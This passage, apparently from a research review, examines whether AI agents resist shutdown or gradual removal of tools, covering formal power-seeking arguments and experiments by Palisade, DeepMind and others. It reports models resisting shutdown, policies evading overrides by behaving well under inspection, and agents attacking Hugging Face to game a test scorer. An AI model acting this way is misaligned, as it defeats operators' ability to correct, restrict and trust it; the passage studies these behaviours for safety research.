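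Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal and that training selects it at random from the set of goals compatible with the training data. Thorstad's doubt also applies to this assumption. The compatible set includes reward functions that assign arbitrary numbers to every state outside the training data. The CoinRun agent learned a much less arbitrary goal, a simple one that had always coincided with the intended goal in training.

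Their shutdown argument starts with the agent in a new state from which it cannot reach any state it visited in training. One action leads to shutdown. No reward is negative, and the agent collects the shutdown state's reward only once. Some of the other states are *recurrent*, meaning that the agent can keep returning to them. Let *V* be the discounted number of times that the agent can visit one of these states, with a visit at the next step counting as 1. When rewards are positive, the proof goes as follows:

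1. If shutdown is optimal, its reward must be at least *V* times the recurrent state's reward.
2. If γ is high enough, *V* is greater than 1, so shutdown has the higher reward of the two.
3. Swap the two rewards. The agent can now collect the higher one repeatedly in the recurrent state or the lower one once by shutting down, so it avoids shutdown.
4. Neither state appeared in training, so the swap does not change which actions were optimal there. The new reward function is still training-compatible.

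Each suitable recurrent state provides a different swap. With *n* such states, Turner and Tadepalli's theorem implies that at least *n* times as many compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown as favour accepting it. The condition on *V* is easy to meet. At γ = 0.9, it holds for any room that the agent can reach within 22 steps and stay in.

### Replacing shutdown with a lock

The argument depends heavily on shutdown giving a reward only once. Suppose the robot chooses between shutdown and ten new rooms one step away, with γ = 0.9 and independent uniform rewards. If shutdown gives a reward at every step, as in the model of Turner and colleagues, it is the best choice for 1 goal in 11. If it gives a reward only once, it is the best choice for about 1 goal in 110 billion.

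A robot that accepts a lock keeps collecting rewards in the rooms that remain. Repeated visits therefore favour accepting and resisting equally, and step 2 no longer works. Suppose all the rooms are new to the robot, they are the same outcomes whether or not it resists, and jamming the lock delays it by one step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, accepting a lock on room 4 is then better than jamming it under about 96% of compatible goals.

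No swap of rewards can make the argument work. Swapping the rewards of rooms 4 and 7 can change the choice of a robot whose favourite is room 7, but not the choice of one whose favourite is room 5. Retargetability requires a rearrangement that works for both, and none exists, because it would have to pair each goal in the 96% with a different goal in the remaining 4%. If the robot's history makes the outcomes distinct and jamming carries no penalty, a matching is possible again, but only one copy fits, so the guaranteed share returns to half.

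Step 4 fails if the robot visited the rooms in training. Suppose all ten doors were open and the robot always entered room 7. A swap that makes another room better would contradict this behaviour, so the resulting reward function would no longer be compatible. If we assume that room 7 is strictly the best and rewards are otherwise uniform, the shares of goals that favour jamming a lock are as follows:

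| Room about to be locked | Cost of jamming per step | All goals | Training-compatible goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room 7 | 0 | 10% | 100% |
| Room 7 | 0.1 | 3.5% | 35% |
| Any other room | 0 | 10% | 0% |
| Any other room | 0.1 | 3.5% | 0% |

Averaged over the ten rooms, the share is the same as before, but training has concentrated all of the resistance on one lock. An operator who knows what the robot did in training can tell which lock it is likely to resist. That knowledge does not help with a room that was closed throughout training. If room 4 was closed and the robot chose room 7 from the other nine, room 4 is still the best of the ten under 10% of compatible goals.

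Developers could also lock rooms during training. If the robot lets its favourite room be locked when it could have jammed the lock, every goal under which jamming would have been better is removed from the compatible set. Some of the remaining goals include an aversion to interference that outweighs the loss from an early lock but not the loss from a late one. An operator who plans to lock nine rooms therefore needs training examples from the end of the series as well as the beginning.

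### Learning while something overrides the agent

What an agent learns from such examples depends on the learning algorithm and on how the restriction works. Langlois and Everitt study the override model, in which something changes the agent's chosen action before the agent carries it out. They identify two ways a policy could evade overrides. It could steer towards states where overrides are less restrictive, for instance by first disabling an off-switch. It could also change its own structure or immediate choices to avoid triggering overrides, for instance by appearing harmless to an inspector.

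Common learning algorithms differ in which of these strategies they encourage:

- *Q-learning* estimates an action's value by assuming that the best available action will follow. It ignores overrides and learns the policy that would be best without them, so it has no incentive to evade them in either way.
- *Sarsa* uses a specific next action in its estimate. If this is the action the policy would have chosen, Sarsa ignores overrides too. If it is the action that actually occurred, Sarsa learns to avoid states in which overrides will reduce its reward, but it ignores the override of its present action.
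- *Evolution strategies*, which select whole policies by their total reward, take overrides fully into account and can learn both kinds of evasion.

Experiments in small environments matched these predictions. In one, a supervisor simulated the agent's policy before letting it act on a real task. Evolution strategies found a policy that behaved properly in the simulation but exploited a flaw in the real task's reward.

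Ignoring overrides has a drawback. In another environment, drinking a bottle of whisky gave the agent a small reward but made many of its later actions random. The algorithms that left the off-switch alone also learned to drink the whisky, because they ignored the randomness as well as the overrides.

The result about Q-learning offers limited reassurance about gradual removal because its convergence proof requires the agent to carry out every action in every state infinitely often. If an operator permanently forbids the robot to enter room 4, the robot never carries out that action again, and the proof no longer applies. A robot that had already learned the value of entering room 4 would keep its old estimate, since no new experience would correct it. It might keep choosing the forbidden action indefinitely without learning to resist the ban, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

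Whether the override model applies also depends on how the operator removes the option. The model fits a filter that blocks an agent's commands well, but it usually doesn't fit a cancelled key card, because the robot still carries out its chosen action and the door fails to open. If the locks are part of the state, Q-learning can learn to jam them whenever that earns more reward. The proofs concern algorithms that store a separate value for every action in every state, so extending them to large neural networks would need further argument.

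### Goals about actions and instructions

The corridor calculations attach rewards to the rooms where the robot ends up, but a trained agent may also care about what it does. In Turner and Tadepalli's example from Montezuma's Revenge, the agent will die unless its first action is to climb down the ladder. If the reward depends only on the first action, at least four times as many reward functions favour one of the four other actions as favour climbing down, so the agent tends to die. If the reward depends on where the agent ends up, it tends to survive. Turner and Tadepalli consider agents that are retargetable only over actions to be less worrying, but also less useful.

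The result for the corridor also changes if the robot's goal can assign any value to any sequence of actions. Suppose the robot either jams the lock or waits, then pushes one of the ten doors. Pushing a locked door is still an action, so ten sequences begin with jamming and ten with waiting, however many rooms the operator locks. If the values are independent and identically distributed, jamming is best with a probability of 50%, compared with as high as 91% when the goal concerned outcomes and the operator locked nine rooms at once.

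The theorems can cover such goals if the modeller records the robot's actions in the state. But this makes the two sets of ten sequences copies of each other. The theorem then implies that each set is at least as likely as the other to contain the best sequence, which gives no reason to expect resistance.

Few useful agents would have goals that assign arbitrary values to sequences of actions. An agent that follows instructions is more realistic, and its goal also depends on history, because the right room to enter depends on what the operator said earlier. Turner and Tadepalli require every rearranged parameter to stay in the set of parameters under consideration. Suppose this set contains ten goals of the form "settle in room *i* and leave the locks alone". Rearranging them changes the room but never makes jamming the locks better, so none of the ten goals favours resistance.

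If the goal is only "settle in room *i*", the robot has a reason to jam the lock on room 4 whenever the operator has sent it there. An agent that follows its instructions faithfully can therefore resist a removal if it treats the lock as an obstacle to its task, but it will comply if it treats the lock as a newer instruction. A reward function over rooms and locks may not be able to express this difference, because the corridor can end up in the same state whether the operator turned the lock or it slipped shut by accident. The operator may want the robot to respect the lock in the first case and open it in the second.

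## What trained systems do when options are withdrawn

An agent that resists a restriction might be keeping its options open, trying to finish its work, or misunderstanding its instructions. Most experiments have studied shutdown, where these explanations are hard to separate because the agent loses all its options at once.

### Three explanations of resistance

Suppose a coding agent has ten tools, and its present task needs only one of them, a code editor. The operator starts to withdraw a tool and the agent interferes. There are at least three possible explanations:

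- *Option preservation.* The agent tends to keep tools available whether or not its task needs them.
- *Task completion.* The agent is trying to finish its task, and losing the tool would prevent that.
- *Misread instructions.* The agent would comply if it understood that the removal takes priority over the task.

An experimenter could tell them apart by varying how many tools the operator removes, whether the task needs those tools, and what notice the agent gets.

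| Change to the experiment | Option preservation | Task completion | Misread instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a tool the task does not need | Some resistance | None | Little, since nothing conflicts |
| Remove several such tools at once | More resistance | None | Little |
| Remove the editor after the task is finished | Some resistance | None | Little |
| Remove the editor mid-task, with a clear notice that this takes priority | Resistance may continue | Resistance may continue | None |

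Growing resistance would not be enough to show that an agent is trying to preserve its options. If the operator removes ten tools in random order, the chance that the editor is next rises from 1 in 10 at the first removal to 1 in 2 at the ninth, provided it is still available. An agent that needs the editor for its task, and cares only about that task, would therefore also have more reason to resist later removals. The experimenter would have to guarantee that the editor stays available and test whether resistance still grows as the other nine tools are removed.

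Evidence that an agent protects options only to complete its task would not contradict the theorems, since a robot whose only goal is to reach room 7 has no reason to protect room 4. If an agent protected tools its task did not need, that behavior would need another explanation, such as an expectation of new tasks later.

### Palisade's shutdown experiments

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, ran the best-known shutdown experiments in 2025 and published a fuller version in 2026. As Thorstad describes them, thirteen language models worked through a list of maths problems, using a command to request each new one. Partway through, they received a warning that the next request would trigger a shutdown. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

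OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Thorstad finds this unsurprising, because the models had a task to complete and no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. When the user's message told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the message added that it should comply even if this interfered with the task. Its rate fell to 2% when the message gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

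Thorstad warns against drawing broad conclusions from one study of a single task in which nothing harmful was at stake. He also argues that the problem lay largely with Grok 4. That is a fair reading of the results when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the user's message, but the instruction's placement also mattered. Palisade reported that o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, resisted in 23.4% of runs when the instruction was in the system prompt, the general instructions a model receives before the user's message. In a one-week project for BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, a participant repeated this test 100 times and found a rate of about 15% (95% confidence interval 8% to 22%).

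In December 2025, according to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), Palisade also tested a robot and observed some resistance to shutdown.

### Google DeepMind's reply

Google DeepMind's interpretability team built a similar environment for *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. The model had to collect several maths problems and submit all the answers at the end. When it requested the third problem, a message warned that the next request would shut it down, so allowing the shutdown meant leaving the task unfinished.

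The team ran 1,000 episodes with Gemini 2.5 Pro in each condition and counted only an immediate next request as compliance.

| Condition | Compliance |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to comply with any shutdown message | 84% |
| Clear statement that shutdown takes precedence, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
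| No advance instruction, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

Gemini complied with the shutdown in 7% of episodes. Non-compliance in the other 93% covers trying to submit its answers early or save its results, as well as sabotaging the shutdown. Palisade's measure counted only successful interference, so the two sets of rates are not directly comparable.

o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 episodes under each of the last three conditions. The BlueDot participant gave o4-mini similar instructions in Palisade's own environment and saw no resistance in 100 runs. Zero cases in 1,000 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, and zero in 100 with a rate of up to about 3%.

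Google DeepMind concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour better than a survival drive did. The last condition in the table is good evidence against a strong general tendency to preserve options, because shutdown removes as many options after the task as during it. However, it does not show whether the behaviour came from trying to complete the task or from misreading the instructions, since postponing the shutdown removes both the unfinished task and the conflict between instructions.

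With the advance instruction in place, Gemini's written reasoning in every episode of non-compliance included a statement that the model needed to complete its task or avoid losing its progress. In 89% of those episodes, the reasoning also included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge.

The clear instructions gave shutdown priority and explained that complying meant requesting the next problem. The explanation was added because Gemini had sometimes stopped issuing commands, apparently trying to cooperate. Thorstad attributes the improvement to this explanation, but the two changes were made together, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

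Palisade also tried clearer instructions in its follow-up, but they did not eliminate resistance. Palisade's wording again worked less well when the DeepMind team used it in its own environment. The team took this as further evidence that the models were very sensitive to phrasing, and accepted that both sets of results are consistent with a mild preference for self-preservation.

In the comments on the post, one reader disagreed that ambiguity explained the behaviour. The reader argued that the models may have recognised that avoiding shutdown would help them finish, but given more weight to an explicit instruction. Developers could suppress each such behaviour with another instruction, the reader added, but the reasoning behind it would remain. A member of the team replied that there are two kinds of instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, the model avoids shutdown because it would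 interrupt the current task. In the general kind, training has made the model tend to preserve itself whatever the task. The team member thought that the narrow kind, together with instruction-following, could explain all the results. The reader answered that the narrow reasoning was what had worried people all along, since being switched off interferes with so many tasks.

The two accounts largely agree about what happened but disagree about how worrying it is. For an operator who withdraws tools one at a time, it matters whether the agent's behavior comes from narrow reasoning about its task or from a general tendency. Narrow reasoning gives the agent a motive to protect the tools its task needs, whereas a general tendency could make it protect any of them.

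### Newer tests of shutdown requests

The models in those experiments date from 2025. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), including Thornley, tested seven newer ones. They inserted a shutdown request partway through recordings of agents at work and noted how each model responded. The model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator. They ran 63,000 tests, divided equally among software repairs (SWE-bench Verified), command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2) and real conversations between developers and coding agents (SWE-chat).

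| | Software repairs | Command-line tasks | Developer conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses that did not comply | 0.8% | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| *Reasons given in those responses:* | | | |
| Task comes first, or is nearly finished | 26% | 27% | 34% |
| Request seems suspicious | 8% | 39% | 21% |
| Agreed to stop but chose "defer", or took the request as a deadline | 6% | 1% | 19% |
| No reason given | 52% | 24% | 9% |
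| Other | 8% | 9% | 17% |

The open-weight Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest non-compliance rate, 11.7% on command-line tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% in all three settings. On the first two sets of tasks, non-compliance usually meant that the model kept working, which is milder than the interference Palisade counted. The test also could not detect an agent that would have discouraged its operator from sending the request.

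Doubts about who sent the request explain only some of the non-compliance. In developer conversations, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed the signature, though these were less than 1% of all responses in that setting. In one case, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown and then asked to postpone it because the model had not yet submitted a finished repair.

In an earlier version of the test with no signature to check, Fable 5's rate on command-line tasks was 23% rather than 0%, and Qwen's was 47.5%. Caution about unverified requests can be reasonable. When Biyani and colleagues planted unauthorised stop requests in files and query results, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, while Fable 5 obeyed one and Qwen none.

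Compliance also varied with the kind of request. Models complied most often when told that the task had been cancelled, which fits the task-completion explanation. But that message did not explicitly ask the model to shut down, so the result is not directly comparable with the others. On software repairs, models failed to comply most often when warned that they had used 95% of their token budget (their allowance of text) and must stop. Kimi responded, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". This resembles the robot hurrying into room 7 before the operator locks it, although here the operator had asked for a complete stop.

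Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that stated reasons are weak evidence of motive, and their summary has no separate category for keeping options open. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about two other studies of self-preservation, one of which put sixteen models in acute crises such as imminent shutdown. Harmful action was the only way for a model to preserve its goal in those scenarios, so the model may have been solving the immediate problem it was given. The review finds that the evidence cannot yet distinguish instrumental self-preservation from simpler patterns that the scenarios trigger.

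### Tests of partial restriction

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have withdrawn an agent's tools, permissions or budget one step at a time and measured resistance at each step. The prediction that resistance grows as options run out has therefore not been tested directly. The shutdown experiments are not a substitute, because they vary neither the number of options lost nor their relevance to the task.

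The closest experiments test single restrictions. For *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) trained models on different constitutions, or written sets of principles. One described a virtuous agent with its own projects and a sense of dignity, and another described an agent subordinate to human authority. In one test, a simulated colleague with plausible authority pressed the model over several turns to give up something such as computing power or the ability to act without approval. In another, the model read staff emails about a planned change, such as a new approval step or reduced access to tools.

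The "virtuous" models resisted significantly more than the "subordinate" ones in both tests. In the test with the colleague, the gap widened with further training on the constitutions. So two models that lose the same options can respond very differently because of the values they learned, and counting their options wouldn't predict that difference. However, the email test measures resistance very broadly. It includes blackmail but also requests for reconsideration, which an operator might welcome.

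Telling an agent that its authority has been withdrawn can change what it does even when it isn't resisting. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, studied five models whose authority for an action could lapse before they carried it out. A timely notice prevented nearly all unauthorised actions by the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models and fewer by Qwen and Gemma. Without a notice, all five mostly went ahead, even when they could have looked up the change. An experiment on gradual removal would have to distinguish this inattention from resistance. In the small tests in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), every agent stopped at a notice denying access, but the most capable model went ahead when its instructions said that the owner had authorised the task. Both studies suggest that agents act on the information they are given about their authority.

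Coding agents also perform worse under tighter permissions. *Permission Denied* (2026) compared twelve combinations of model and software under ordinary permissions, without administrator rights, and under a strict policy derived from US government security standards. All twelve solved fewer tasks at higher cost under the strict policy. The model Luna, run in the Codex coding tool, solved 71.9% of tasks with ordinary permissions, 56.6% without administrator rights, and 53.9% under the strict policy.

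Most of Luna's loss in task success came at the first step, whereas each lock in the ten-room corridor reduces POWER by more than the last. Both results can hold, because the permission levels are not equal steps and the experiment measured success on a fixed set of tasks rather than POWER. Still, the experiment shows that an operator cannot assume that early restrictions will have the smallest effect. Each agent worked under one policy throughout a task, so the experiment did not test whether an agent would resist a change in policy.

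Research on limited resources has a similar gap. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) trains agents that see their remaining budget after every turn, but it fixes the total at the start and leaves changes to the budget during a task to future work. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), simulated agents lose energy at every step and die when it runs out. This loss is a rule of the simulation, so there is no operator decision for the agents to resist.

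An experiment that removes an agent's options step by step could borrow a control from *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). In that benchmark, a model judges a replacement decision twice on the same performance figures, once as the system in use and once as its proposed successor. The benchmark measures how often the model's recommendation changes with its role. An experimenter could likewise ask an agent twice whether the operator should withdraw a tool, once when the tool is its own and once when it belongs to another agent doing the same work. If the agent objected only to losing its own tool, concern for the task would be a less likely explanation.

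### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI for a total of six days, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported on what the agents had done and why in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they inferred that the agents' motive was to understand how the test's scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), in a post with the same title as the report, adds that within four hours the agents had found a general way to cheat, and that they then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it.

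That motive is closer to task completion than to option preservation. The agents sought particular information because it would help them score well, and nothing in this account suggests that they were gathering access in case it became useful later. The incident also does not test how they would respond to having options removed, because they were crossing existing boundaries and no operator was withdrawing anything.

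It also does not rule out a wider tendency to preserve options. The investigators had to infer the motive from records, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. But if the inference is right, agents can break through restrictions on a large scale to pursue one narrow aim. An operator who found that an agent readily gave up unnecessary tools would still not know how the agent would react to losing a tool it needed.
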